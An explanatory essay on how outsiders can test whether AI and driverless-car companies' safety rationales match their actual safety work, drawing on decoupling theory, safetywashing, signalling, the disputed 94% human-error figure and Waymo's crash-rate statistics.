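# Checking whether an industry's safety rationale for its AI research matches the safety work it does

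## What it means for a safety rationale to match the work

Companies that develop artificial intelligence often argue that their research should be done, or permitted, because it will prevent harm. Such an argument is a safety rationale. Developers of driverless cars point to road deaths. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, point to the dangers of AI itself and argue that careful people need to study them at first hand. Regulators, investors, job applicants and people who share the road with driverless cars all have reason to ask whether the rationale is true of the company that offers it, but most of them don't have access to the company's records.

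Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, gives a typical road-safety rationale. Waymo's *Our mission is to be the world's most trusted driver* begins with the 1.4 million people who die in traffic crashes each year and continues, "The status quo is not acceptable." Waymo's *Our Approach to Safety* makes the same argument with a lower toll, 1.19 million, and claims that autonomous driving "can save lives".

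Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives a stranger rationale. In *Claude's Constitution*, the company's account of how it wants its models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith write that AI might be one of the most dangerous technologies in human history and that Anthropic is building it anyway. They call this "a calculated bet," reasoning that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. They also call commercial success central to the company's mission, because it allows research on frontier models and gives Anthropic more influence on policy and industry norms.

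Waymo's and Anthropic's rationales need different evidence. People die on the roads with or without Waymo, so an outsider can at least compare its cars with human drivers. Anthropic's bet succeeds only if AI development goes better with the company at the frontier than it would have without it, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it. In both cases, though, the outsider wants to know whether the company's work supports its stated reason for doing it.

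### Three ways the match can fail

A company may not do the safety work it cites, or it may do the work without reducing the harm. A rationale that once matched the work may also have stopped matching it.

Since a 1977 paper by John Meyer and Brian Rowan, sociologists have used "decoupling" to mean a gap between an organisation's formal policy and its daily practice. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Bromley and Powell argued that this usage hid a more common and more consequential gap, between means and ends. The first gap is now called policy–practice decoupling. In the second, means–ends decoupling, an organisation does what its policy says, but the activity does not produce the result that justified it.

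*Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) cites a report by the charity Christian Aid that British American Tobacco had formal health and safety policies while labourers in Brazil and Kenya worked without protective clothing. This is policy–practice decoupling. Nestlé's work against child labour on cocoa farms is an example of means–ends decoupling. The company made substantive efforts to monitor its supply chain and remedy the problems it found, including through local training, but many years later child labour had still not fallen substantially (Athanasopoulou, Marti and colleagues, 2024, *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling*). If an AI developer promised to test every model for dangerous abilities before release, skipping the tests would be policy–practice decoupling, while running all of them with tests too crude to find the ability in question would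 be means–ends decoupling.

Bromley and Powell expect monitoring and transparency to narrow the gap between policy and practice, but to do far less about the gap between activity and result, where the link is opaque. In the second case, they argue, monitoring and evaluation make organisations more complex internally, keep them constantly reforming and often divert resources from their core goals. The management scholar Frank Wijen went further in 2014, arguing that strictly enforcing a standard can itself make the goal harder to reach, because uniform rules fit badly with problems that differ from place to place.

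There is some evidence for Wijen's worry. Athanasopoulou and colleagues compared four multinationals under similar outside pressure, using 81 interviews and 70 documents. The two companies with small means–ends gaps kept learning about conditions at particular sites and adapted their practices to them. The two with large gaps concentrated on making practices uniform across the company. The sample is small, and the researchers judged success largely by the perceptions of managers and intended beneficiaries. But they infer that this kind of experimentation is harder for outsiders to evaluate. An outsider who gives a company credit for consistent procedures may therefore be crediting one with a large means–ends gap.

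Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, object to putting the two gaps under one name, because policy–practice decoupling concerns how an organisation keeps its legitimacy, while a means–ends gap is a technical matter of ineffective tools. That seems a good reason to check a company for both gaps separately. Their other objection, which matters more in practice, is that ends change and organisations often set them to suit the means they already have. A company could similarly restate the harm it is fighting until the harm fits the research it was going to do anyway, so it helps for an outsider to record the original claim and its date.

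Dates also matter because a company's work can come to match its safety rationale or stop matching it, so a careful check in one year is evidence about that year. Haack and Schoeneborn describe "aspirational talk", in which managers publicly promise to close a gap, find that critics can hold them to the promise, and end up changing what the company does. A match can also lapse. Suppose a company sets up a well-staffed safety team while it has few products, then moves the team's computing power to a product launch. Its old description of itself was true when written but no longer fits the work. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), which discusses how AI developers show good intentions, notes that such signals are hard to read partly because their meaning shifts over time, especially under perverse incentives.

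### Safety work and the safety of work

Research on workplace accidents explains why the means–ends gap is so easy to miss. In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) distinguish "safety work", the activities an organisation carries out to manage safety, from "the safety of work", the absence of injury. Because the safety of work is extremely hard to measure or demonstrate, organisations produce evidence of safety work instead.

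Rae and Provan still see value in the activity. It may prevent injuries, and it helps people make sense of safety in an uncertain world. It also convinces outsiders that the organisation is doing enough, which the organisation needs in order to continue its main business. That last function is close to what a safety rationale does for an AI company.

The argument is a theoretical model, but fieldwork is consistent with it. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, found that safety professionals concentrated on administrative work (rules and requirements), demonstrated work (proving safety to outsiders) and social work (affirming that safety matters). The professionals had more difficulty doing physical safety work, which changes the conditions people work in, inside the organisation. They often could not state an objective for the task they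 were doing, and line managers' aims took priority over their advice.

Here, "safety work" means research, engineering, testing and management done to reduce harm, whether or not it succeeds. The definition includes unsuccessful work because counts of safety staff or safety papers measure activity, not outcomes. Driverless cars crash in public, so people can count the crashes. The worst harms that frontier AI companies warn about have not happened, so it is more tempting to judge those companies' safety work by activity instead of outcomes.

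### Safetywashing

Safetywashing is presenting work as safety progress when it adds little safety, for example when it mainly makes a system more capable. The word is modeled on greenwashing, which means making a company or product look kinder to the environment than it is. Scholl (2022), in *Safetywashing*, proposed the term on 1 July 2022 on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk. Scholl reasoned that because the field of AI alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend) was attracting money and attention, more people would have an incentive to present their projects as helpful to it. One reader replied that the word had been common in AI ethics circles in 2018, mostly on Twitter and perhaps Slack, so Scholl may have been the first to define it at length but not the first to use it.

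The same idea appeared independently in a 2023 forum post, which applied it to companies as well as products. One example was a company that starts a safety team, features it in publicity but gives it little power. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) later used the word more narrowly, to mean passing off gains in general capability as gains in safety.

The comparison with greenwashing is flawed in one respect, as a reader of the 2023 post noticed. Anyone with the data can add up a company's carbon emissions, but there is no agreed method for making advanced AI safe, so the charge of "safetywashing" could be used to attack people who merely favour a different approach. A researcher who thinks the catastrophic scenarios are far-fetched and works on biased medical software instead is making AI safer in the ordinary sense of the word. The post's author mostly accepted the point,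 but doubted that the right approach to climate or animal welfare is as settled as the reader supposed. The charge is fairest when critics judge a company's work against the particular harm that the company itself named.

### Why outsiders cannot simply look

Buyers can use a product for years without finding out whether the seller told the truth about its safety, whereas they can soon check most other claims for themselves. A passenger who gets out of a driverless taxi unhurt has learned almost nothing about its crash rate, because human drivers also complete nearly all their trips without injuring anyone. Someone who uses a chatbot every day learns even less about whether the model could help a stranger make a weapon.

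The company has logs, test results and internal reports that outsiders lack. Economists call this information asymmetry, and disclosure reduces it only as far as the company or the law allows. Waymo publishes useful crash data, for example, but it describes itself as "voluntarily sharing" them, which implies that the company decides whether to publish.

A safety rationale on a company's website is close to what Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, calls cheap talk, which is communication that is costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, lecture notes for an MIT course, points out that such talk conveys nothing if the speaker wants the same response from the listener whatever the truth is. A company that wants permission to continue its research is in roughly that position.

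Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer believes 40% of companies offering a safety rationale are careful, meaning they do the work behind it, and the rest are careless. If offering the rationale costs nothing, all the careless companies offer it too, so hearing it tells the observer nothing, and the chance that a given speaker is careful remains 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6), or 40%. If a false claim is expensive enough that only one careless company in ten will risk it, the chance rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.06), about 87%. If being believed is worth B to any company, and the claim costs a careful company c and a careless one C, then only careful companies will make the claim when c < B < C. The claim therefore has to cost careless companies more than careful ones, and a high cost alone does not help.

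*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that talk is sometimes credible but does not generally work. Talk can inform when speaker and listener want some of the same things. A driverless-car company that expects one bad crash to shut down its service shares the regulator's interest in finding faults early, so its private warning about a fault is more credible than its advertising.

Where interests diverge, outsiders can look for costly signals. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines these as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down. It distinguishes four mechanisms and gives examples from AI:

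- tying hands, by making a commitment in public, such as a promise to test and evaluate models;
- sunk costs, paid at the start, such as large investments in testing facilities;
- installment costs, which fall due later, such as sustained verification of AI systems;
- reducible costs, paid up front but recoverable over time, such as investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

The last of these is the weakest evidence of concern for safety, at least when the company earns the money back through ordinary business. A company might pay for interpretable models because they are easier to debug. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* uses the word "fakeability" for how easy it is to send a signal successfully without doing the thing it stands for. People can disagree about how fakeable a signal is, as they did over an early proposal for AI research. In reply to Scholl's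 post, Dan Hendrycks, one of the researchers behind the 2024 study, recommended a questionnaire on which researchers would explain how their paper reduces catastrophic risk. Another reader expected people to fill it in the way students fill in ethics forms, at the last minute and to suit the examiner. A colleague of Hendrycks answered that a written explanation at least gives critics something fixed to attack, whereas talk can change with the audience.

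Even a signal that is very hard to fake shows only that a company means what it says. The company may still spend heavily on safety work that fails.

### What a mismatch says about motive

A gap between a safety rationale and the work can arise without anyone intending to deceive. Crilly and colleagues studied 17 multinationals, matched by industry and size, only some of which had carried out their social-responsibility policies. They interviewed 169 executives and 190 outsiders, such as campaigners, regulators and investors. When outsiders could not see what a firm was doing, managers who left its policies unimplemented did so deliberately, which the study calls "faking it". The gap tended to be unintended when outsiders wanted incompatible things. In these cases, which the study calls "muddling through", it emerged as managers in different parts of the firm read the situation differently.

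None of the 17 was an AI company, and the interviews date from 2005 to 2007. But frontier AI companies face both conditions at once. Outsiders see little of what happens inside them and disagree about what safety should mean, with some pressing for less biased models and others for protection against catastrophe. A company may miss a commitment because it was deceitful or because it was confused, and usually only evidence from inside the company can show which.

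The opposite mistake is to stop after finding a selfish motive. Hotels that ask guests to reuse their towels save on laundry, but they probably save some water too. Athanasopoulou and colleagues compared companies and found that those with small means–ends gaps had what they call a confident business case for social responsibility, while those with large gaps had a defensive one. If Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers would have on the same trips, that reduction is real whether or not Waymo profits from it. The profit motive does affect how long the work will continue once it stops making money.

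### The chain from premise to durability

A safety rationale implies a chain of claims that an outsider can test one at a time. Strong support for one claim does not make up for the failure of another. For example, a company can publish hundreds of sound papers about a harm that its products do nothing to reduce.

| Link | What an outsider asks | What a bad answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | Is the harm real, and could this research reduce it? | The rationale fails before any work begins |
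| Inputs | How much money, computing power and staff time goes to safety work? | Policy–practice decoupling |
| Outputs | What has the company published, tested and promised, and has it kept the promises? | Policy–practice decoupling, or safetywashing |
| Measured effect | Has the harm fallen, and compared with what? | Means–ends decoupling |
| Inside evidence | Do internal records, testimony and audits bear out the public account? | A false or mistaken account of any earlier link |
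| Durability | Will the company still have reason to do the work when its systems are more capable or its rivals closer? | A match that has lapsed or soon will |

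## The claim that driverless cars are developed to save lives

More than a million people die on the world's roads each year. Proponents of driverless cars argue that human error causes nearly all crashes, and that computers don't drink, text or fall asleep. They conclude that replacing human drivers would prevent most of these deaths, and that each year of delay leads to deaths that could have been prevented.

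In the 2010s, executives claimed that driverless cars would save lives. The writer Dan Albert collected examples in Popular Science's *Driverless car proponents love this stat. Too bad it's a wreck*, an excerpt from a 2019 book. Anthony Levandowski, who led driverless-car projects at Google and Uber, told the New Yorker, "Every year that we delay this, more people die." Elon Musk told reporters that if a negative article put people off using an autonomous vehicle, "you're killing people." Government officials agreed. Elaine Chao, then US transportation secretary, wrote that "the major factor in 94 percent of all fatal crashes is human error."

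That percentage is the easiest part of the argument to check, because the US government published the survey behind it.

### Where the 94% comes from

From July 2005 to the end of 2007, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US vehicle safety standards, sent researchers to crash scenes. They monitored police and ambulance radio to arrive before anyone cleared the road. The *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008) covers 5,471 of these crashes, weighted to represent about 2.2 million nationwide. It includes only crashes that happened between 6 a.m. and midnight, brought out an ambulance and left at least one light passenger vehicle needing a tow. The sample therefore excludes the hours from midnight to 6 a.m., when drunk driving is common, and it is not a sample of fatal crashes specifically.

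For each crash, the researchers worked out a chain of events and picked one "critical reason", the immediate reason for whatever made the crash imminent. It is often the last failure in the chain. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), a short memo on the survey, reports that researchers assigned the critical reason to the driver in 94% of crashes, to the vehicle in 2% and to the road or weather in 2%, with 2% unknown. NHTSA warns in italics that the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash."

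The 2008 report's example cases show why the warning is needed. In one, the driver of a pickup truck with almost no tread on its rear tyres accelerated to pass a minivan in the rain, on a curving highway that was narrowing from four lanes to three. The truck slid into a concrete barrier. The researchers recorded the tyres and the wet road as associated factors, but the critical reason was the driver's decision to go too fast for the conditions. In another case, a driver turned left across traffic while headlight glare obscured her view, and the critical reason was her misjudgment of the gap. The researchers did assign the critical reason to the road in a third case, where leaves and branches completely covered a stop sign. The 2% attributed to vehicles is probably too low as well, since nobody inspected the vehicles in detail and the researchers mostly noted faults visible from outside.

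Daniel Blower, a crash researcher at the University of Michigan, explained the pattern to Albert: "the driver is the last thing that can do anything to avoid the crash." Drivers get through a badly designed junction safely thousands of times, but when one of them fails to, the crash is counted in the 94%.

Of the crashes that researchers assigned to drivers, 41% involved recognition errors such as inattention, and in another 7% the driver had usually fallen asleep. A computer could plausibly avoid many of these. A further 33% involved decision errors, such as speeding, misjudging a gap or wrongly assuming what another driver would do. Software can also misjudge gaps and other drivers. In Fraunhofer's *Autonomous Driving*, driverless-car safety specialist Philip Koopman objects to the inference that the cars will be almost 20 times safer because only the other 6% of crashes would remain. That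 would require software that makes no mistakes and handles every hazard that human drivers failed to handle.

Officials began omitting these qualifications early. FleetOwner's *The 94% number* (2016) reported that by January 2016 Mark Rosekind, then head of NHTSA, was applying the 94% figure to fatal crashes. Vice quoted NHTSA's web page on automated vehicles as calling the figure "one critical and tragic fact".

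In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the National Transportation Safety Board, asked for the removal of the 94 percent figure. The board investigates transport disasters and recommends changes but does not regulate. In Transport Topics' *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading*, she said the figure was inaccurate and excused everyone other than drivers, including the transportation department itself, from improving safety. NHTSA dropped it within days. In Streetsblog's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022), Homendy offered no percentage of her own but added that driverless-car companies had been using the figure to claim "Our car will just fix it."

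### Which roads, and what else would work

Bailey and Erickson (2019) made the fullest critique of the wider argument in *Selling AI*. They noticed that three companies relied on the same figure, the 1.25 million people who died in crashes worldwide each year. After a fatal crash in California, Tesla said that about 900,000 of those people would live if cars everywhere were as safe as its own already were. General Motors cited the figure in a report and invited readers to imagine a world with no crashes. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, predicted in 2018 that driverless cars would reduce annual deaths by the full 1.25 million.

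Bailey and Erickson first object that this total covers every country, while developers were designing for a few. Cars built to follow lane markings, kerbs and traffic lights already struggled in American construction zones. Many Indian roads have few markings and are permanently under repair, and the chairman of India's largest carmaker doubted that any technology would work where "nobody obeys any of the driving rules." At least 25 countries have higher road death rates per head than India. The objection has held up fairly well, as Waymo, the largest US operator, was carrying the public in six American metropolitan areas in February 2026.

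Bailey and Erickson miss a further problem with Tesla's figure. Tesla's Autopilot was a driver-assistance system that a human had to supervise, so the company's record was not evidence about driverless cars. Saving 900,000 people out of 1.25 million would also mean a death rate 72% below the world average. A new, expensive car driven mostly in rich countries would compare well with that average whatever was steering it. Koopman suggests a fairer comparison, between a new robotaxi and a new conventional car with the latest safety equipment.

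Their second objection is that the companies' argument crowds out other ways of preventing deaths, mainly the Safe System approach, which accepts that people will make mistakes and designs roads, speeds and vehicles so that those mistakes don't kill. Roundabouts slow traffic and change the angle of collisions, and central barriers stop cars from veering into oncoming traffic. Bailey and Erickson cite a World Resources Institute analysis of 53 countries from 1994 to 2015, which found that the countries that had adopted the approach had the lowest death rates and the fastest declines. Minnesota, an early American adopter, cut deaths by 40% in ten years. They also cite a 2018 plan for ending US road deaths by 2050 that includes driverless cars as one of its steps but relies mainly on Safe System measures, with people still driving.

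These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the policy, because countries that redesign their roads also tend to have newer cars and better hospitals. Smith (2026) makes a simpler point that may be more persuasive. In *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith*, he told the US Senate that other wealthy countries had reduced road deaths without large fleets of automated vehicles, during the same 15 years in which America's road deaths rose. He also said that driving in the United States is twice as dangerous per mile as in Canada or Australia.

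Bailey and Erickson were not concerned enough about the rise in US road deaths after 2011, which they suggested might be normal variation. Deaths went from about 36,000 in 2019 to more than 43,000 in 2021 and were still above 39,000 in 2024. This makes the problem more urgent, but driverless cars are not the only way to address it.

Bailey and Erickson's last complaint is about the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless a bystander diverts it towards one. Hundreds of articles discussed whom a driverless car should hit in a similar emergency. They think participants in the debate took it for granted that machines would replace drivers, and that few asked why companies were arguing from safety. They don't show that companies encouraged the debate, and the writers they mention are mostly pundits, philosophers and journalists. But the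 debate was a poor guide to what would go wrong. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled thousands of cars after some drove through construction zones at speed, that its cars repeatedly failed to stop for school buses, and that NHTSA had told the industry to keep its vehicles out of the way of emergency crews.

For all this, Bailey and Erickson do not dispute that driverless cars could be safe. They object to selling them on that ground alone.

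### The cost of waiting

The strongest reply to the critics is modelling from RAND, an American research organisation. In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) compared allowing driverless cars on sale once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They ran 500 scenarios, varying how fast people buy the cars, how fast the cars improve, how much people travel and whether conventional cars get safer. Early release saved more lives in most scenarios in the near term and in all of them in the long term.

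RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two possible futures. In the first, cars 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of US miles after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators wait for nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040 and account for 80% of miles after 30 years. They save 580,000 lives by the same year.

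A rough calculation, much simpler than RAND's model, explains the gap:

lives saved per year = deaths without the cars × share of miles they drive × how much safer they are

With 37,000 road deaths a year, driverless cars that are 10% safer than human drivers and drive 10% of the miles would save 370 lives a year. Cars that are 90% safer and drive 80% of the miles would save about 26,600. Almost all the benefit comes at that later stage, and early release helps because the cars reach it sooner.

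The result depends heavily on early release speeding up the cars' improvement. Kalra and Groves assume that the cars improve largely by covering more miles in more conditions. If developers could learn nearly as much from simulation, or from tests with a safety driver on board, fewer people would die because of a delay. A public backlash could reverse the result. Kalra warned that one crash "could grind the industry to a halt" and thought the right threshold for release probably lay between just better than average and nearly perfect.

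The cars also have to be safer than human drivers from the start. If they were 10% more dangerous, driving the same 10% of miles would lead to 370 more deaths a year, and RAND acknowledged that there was no accepted method for telling whether a car was safer or more dangerous than a human driver. Koopman disputes the claim that delay kills people on the grounds that immature cars do harm now, while their benefit is only hoped for. Waymo's reported injury-crash rates, which are far below those of human drivers, have weakened this objection in Waymo's case, but they don't show that another company's cars are safe.

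RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, and stated that neither the spouse nor the company had influenced the work. Its article also repeated the claim that human error causes more than 90% of crashes. Neither fact undermines the model, which doesn't depend on the 94% figure. A more serious limitation for the companies' argument is that Kalra and Groves compared introducing driverless cars early with introducing them later, but didn't compare driverless cars with spending the same money on safer junctions.

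### Whether saving lives decides what companies build

Even if driverless cars save lives, and save more per dollar than roundabouts do, a company could still choose its cities, vehicles and customers by revenue alone. Crash data can show whether the cars are safer, and cost comparisons can help decide whether they are the best way to save lives, but a claim about why a company develops them needs evidence about the company's choices.

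One way to get that evidence is to compare where a company deploys with where and how people die. In *Transportation Research Board*, a speech from early 2026, NHTSA head Morrison estimates that about half of US road deaths involve someone not wearing a seat belt, a third involve alcohol or drugs, and a third involve speeding, with some deaths in more than one group. In *Testimony of Jeff Farrah*, given on behalf of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, Farrah (2026) reports that 7,148 pedestrians were killed in 2024 and 5,969 people were killed in crashes involving large trucks in 2022. Rural roads are deadlier per mile than urban ones. A company that deployed wherever it could save the most lives would want to reach drunk drivers late at night and people on fast country roads.

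In February 2026, Waymo's six service areas were Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and Miami. All are large markets for taxi rides and none has a hard winter. A company seeking profit would choose such places, but so would a cautious developer starting on easier roads, and Leonard, Mindell and Stayton (2020) had predicted that rural areas and cold climates would wait longest. Waymo's choice of cities will be better evidence of its priorities once its technology can handle other places. If it could then serve a small southern city with a high rate of road deaths but kept choosing richer cities, its safety rationale would look weaker. The rationale would also look weaker if Waymo could handle faster roads but stayed on slow streets, where it would have little chance to prevent many of the crashes most likely to kill.

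Companies occasionally say why they chose a location. When Cruise, then General Motors' driverless-car subsidiary, planned to operate in New York, it said the city offered "new opportunities to expose our software to unusual situations." Better-trained software may well save lives later, but the reason Cruise gave was unrelated to where New Yorkers were dying in traffic.

The number of lives saved also depends on whom the cars replace. Farrah cites an estimate by Chamber of Progress, a technology-industry group, that replacing 1.3% of California's drivers with autonomous vehicles could have prevented 411 deaths between 2020 and 2022, and replacing 13% could have prevented 1,342. Replacing ten times as many drivers prevents only about three times as many deaths, which suggests that the estimate is based on replacing the most dangerous drivers first. An ordinary taxi service doesn't select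 for those drivers. Some passengers would otherwise have taken a train, and Homendy reckoned that her own commuter railway was 18 times safer than driving. A survey of how robotaxi passengers would otherwise have travelled, broken down by hour, would therefore be good evidence, particularly if it included how many had been drinking.

A developer's choice of vehicle is harder to interpret. Driverless trucks could reduce deaths in truck crashes, but they would also save a good deal in drivers' wages on long highway routes. If a developer sold its collision-avoidance technology cheaply to ordinary carmakers, that would be better evidence that it wants to save lives. As Albert points out, a car can brake for a pedestrian or monitor a blind spot without being driverless.

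### The argument in Congress in 2026

The safety rationale was prominent again in 2026, as Congress drafted a replacement for the surface transportation law due to expire on September 30. Bloomberg Government's *AV Industry Boosts Lobbying While Congress Drafts Highway Bill* (2026) describes a House bill that would have allowed more driverless cars and overridden state laws requiring a driver in commercial vehicles. In May a House committee approved another bill, which included federal safety requirements for driverless trucks. That bill could also have overridden some state and local rules, according to Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act*.

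The Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces February 4th Hearing on Autonomous Vehicles* attributed "approximately 94 percent of all traffic crashes" to human error, four years after NHTSA had dropped that figure. Senator Ted Cruz complained that outdated rules were holding back "lifesaving technology." At the hearing, Farrah called road safety the industry's "primary goal." In July, the columnist John Stossel repeated Musk's accusation in the headline of Reason's *The war on self-driving cars will kill people* (2026).

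Waymo had a better case in 2026 than in 2018, because it could point to its own crash record instead of a global death toll. In *Written Testimony*, Peña (2026), the company's chief safety officer, told senators that a belief in preventing crashes had motivated Waymo from the start. But the testimony also devotes a section to winning a "global AV race" against China and supports a ban on Chinese driverless-car software. There may be good security reasons for the ban. But if every year of delay means more deaths, it should hardly matter which country's software prevents them, so Waymo was pursuing at least one other aim.

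Waymo's four priorities for Congress are mixed evidence too. It asked lawmakers to require every manufacturer to document a safety case (a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use) and to set up a national database of crashes and miles driven. Both rules would apply to Waymo, but it would need less work to comply than most rivals because it already prepares safety cases and publishes crash data. A careful company would want such rules, and so would a market leader hoping to keep competitors out. The other two priorities were accessibility for disabled passengers and an end to requirements for steering wheels and pedals in cars that no human will drive. Peña spoke of a "moral imperative" to invest in safer roads for everyone, but none of the four priorities concerned road design or speed limits.

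Smith, who believes in the technology's potential, urged Congress not to override the states, because it is the states that can order an unsafe vehicle off the road. He also argued that a driverless car's safety is very hard to establish in advance, so the best proxy is the trustworthiness of the company behind it. NHTSA hopes to offer a firmer basis for judging safety. In July Morrison told Bloomberg, in the story Claims Journal carried, that the agency would develop tests of how driverless cars behave on the road and aimed to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends. In June the agency had proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for cars designed never to have a human driver.

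## Testing crash-rate claims against miles driven

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the number of miles driven. To show that its cars are safer than human drivers, a company needs a rate for its cars, a rate for people driving on similar roads, and enough data to rule out chance. Each step involves choices, some of which can change the result severalfold.

### Counting the crashes

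Driverless-car companies in the United States must report crashes to NHTSA under its 2021 Standing General Order. The order covers crashes of vehicles that can at least steer and control their speed at the same time, if the automation was on within 30 seconds of the crash. NHTSA wanted the reports mainly to find defects and enforce recalls, but they are also the only national record of driverless crashes.

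At first, driverless operators had to report any physical contact. One report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers generally have to tell the police only about crashes that injure someone or cause more than about $1,000 of damage, and many don't report even those. About half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund. Comparing raw driverless reports per mile with police records would therefore make the driverless cars look much worse than they are.

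NHTSA narrowed this gap on June 16, 2025, when an amended order set minimum damage thresholds close to those for police reports. A drop in reports after that date may therefore not reflect better driving. The amendment also removed the zip code from the reporting form, making it harder to match a crash to local roads, though NHTSA restored it that September.

The order still does not require companies to report how many miles they drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily and most of its rivals publish little or none, so outsiders can calculate a crash rate for Waymo but not for those rivals. They also have to take Waymo's mileage on trust. Waymo has asked Congress for a national database of crashes and miles, which would help with both problems.

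Even the crash reports need a lot of cleaning. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the IIHS study behind that summary, began with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024, but removing duplicates left only 977 separate incidents. The researchers then excluded those that happened off public roads, with a person driving, or without a real crash, and two with incomplete descriptions, which left 736. They read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159 (22%), of which 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver.

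That judgment is subjective, and companies write the descriptions and often redact parts of them. But the researchers counted every "maybe" as a crash, which raises Waymo's crash rate. They also checked their judgments against signs of police involvement, which appeared in 68% of the crashes they called reportable and 16% of the rest.

### Calculating the rate ratio

Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a human driver in the study period, so 64 crashes come to 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas and years had 900,509 crash involvements in about 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Teoh and colleagues left freeways out of both human figures, because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them at the time. The comparison is then a single division:

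rate ratio = driverless crashes per mile ÷ human crashes per mile = 1.28 ÷ 4.06 = 0.32

A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and 0.32 means 68% fewer crashes per mile.

The human figure counts vehicles in crashes rather than crashes. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo's mileage covers only its own cars, so it should be compared with the rate per driver. Official summaries often give the number of crashes per mile driven by all vehicles instead. Since the average police-reported crash involves about 1.8 vehicles, an analyst who uses those summaries will make a driverless fleet look nearly twice as dangerous as it should.

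The last step is to allow for chance. Statisticians usually treat crash counts as following a Poisson distribution, which describes rare events that happen independently at a steady rate. A good approximation to the 95% confidence interval comes from dividing and multiplying the ratio by

e^(1.96 × √(1/driverless crashes + 1/human crashes))

With 64 driverless crashes and 900,509 human ones, this factor is 1.28, which gives an interval from 0.25 to 0.40, the same as the study's. The human count is so large that it adds almost nothing to the interval's width, so the precision depends on the number of driverless crashes. The interval widens quickly when an analyst divides those crashes into types. For example, Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists, for a ratio of 1.19 and an interval from 0.38 to 3.69, which is too wide to show whether Waymo was better or worse than people at avoiding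 cyclists.

### What Waymo's record shows about injuries

Waymo has since published a much larger comparison, covering 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with a human baseline of 3.77. That is 82% fewer, or about 183 crashes where human drivers would have had 1,024. The reduction is between 79% and 85% by the formula above. The count includes crashes with a reported injury to anyone involved, whoever was at fault.

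The human baseline comes from papers that Waymo employees co-wrote in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Scanlon and colleagues (2024) built it from state police records and official mileage estimates. Kusano and colleagues compared it with Waymo's record at 7.1 million miles in 2024 and at 56.7 million in 2025. Peer reviewers can check a method but not a company's mileage logs, so the IIHS analysis is useful. It handled unreported crashes differently and found 81% fewer injury crashes.

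Waymo assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes and raises the human rate to compensate. This correction is open to objection because the 32% is a national estimate and reporting may differ from city to city. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's cars would have 74% fewer injury crashes instead of 82%.

The choice of roads makes a bigger difference. Waymo's human baseline for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains part of the gap, and geography probably explains most of the rest. IIHS used the whole urban area, including suburbs, while Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and dense neighbourhoods have more crashes. Waymo's approach seems fairer for a taxi service. Both baselines show a reduction in San Francisco,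 of 90% by Waymo's figures and 76% by those of IIHS.

Neither baseline fully accounts for speed. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, said in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) that Waymo's cars had mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less, and that it wasn't fair to compare this with human driving in general. Excluding freeways only partly answers his objection. In the IIHS data, 48% of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 or below, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. The available mileage data can't be used to correct for this or for time of day. Time of day may favour the human drivers, because 27% of their crashes happened in the dark, compared with 41% of Waymo's, and crash rates are generally higher late at night.

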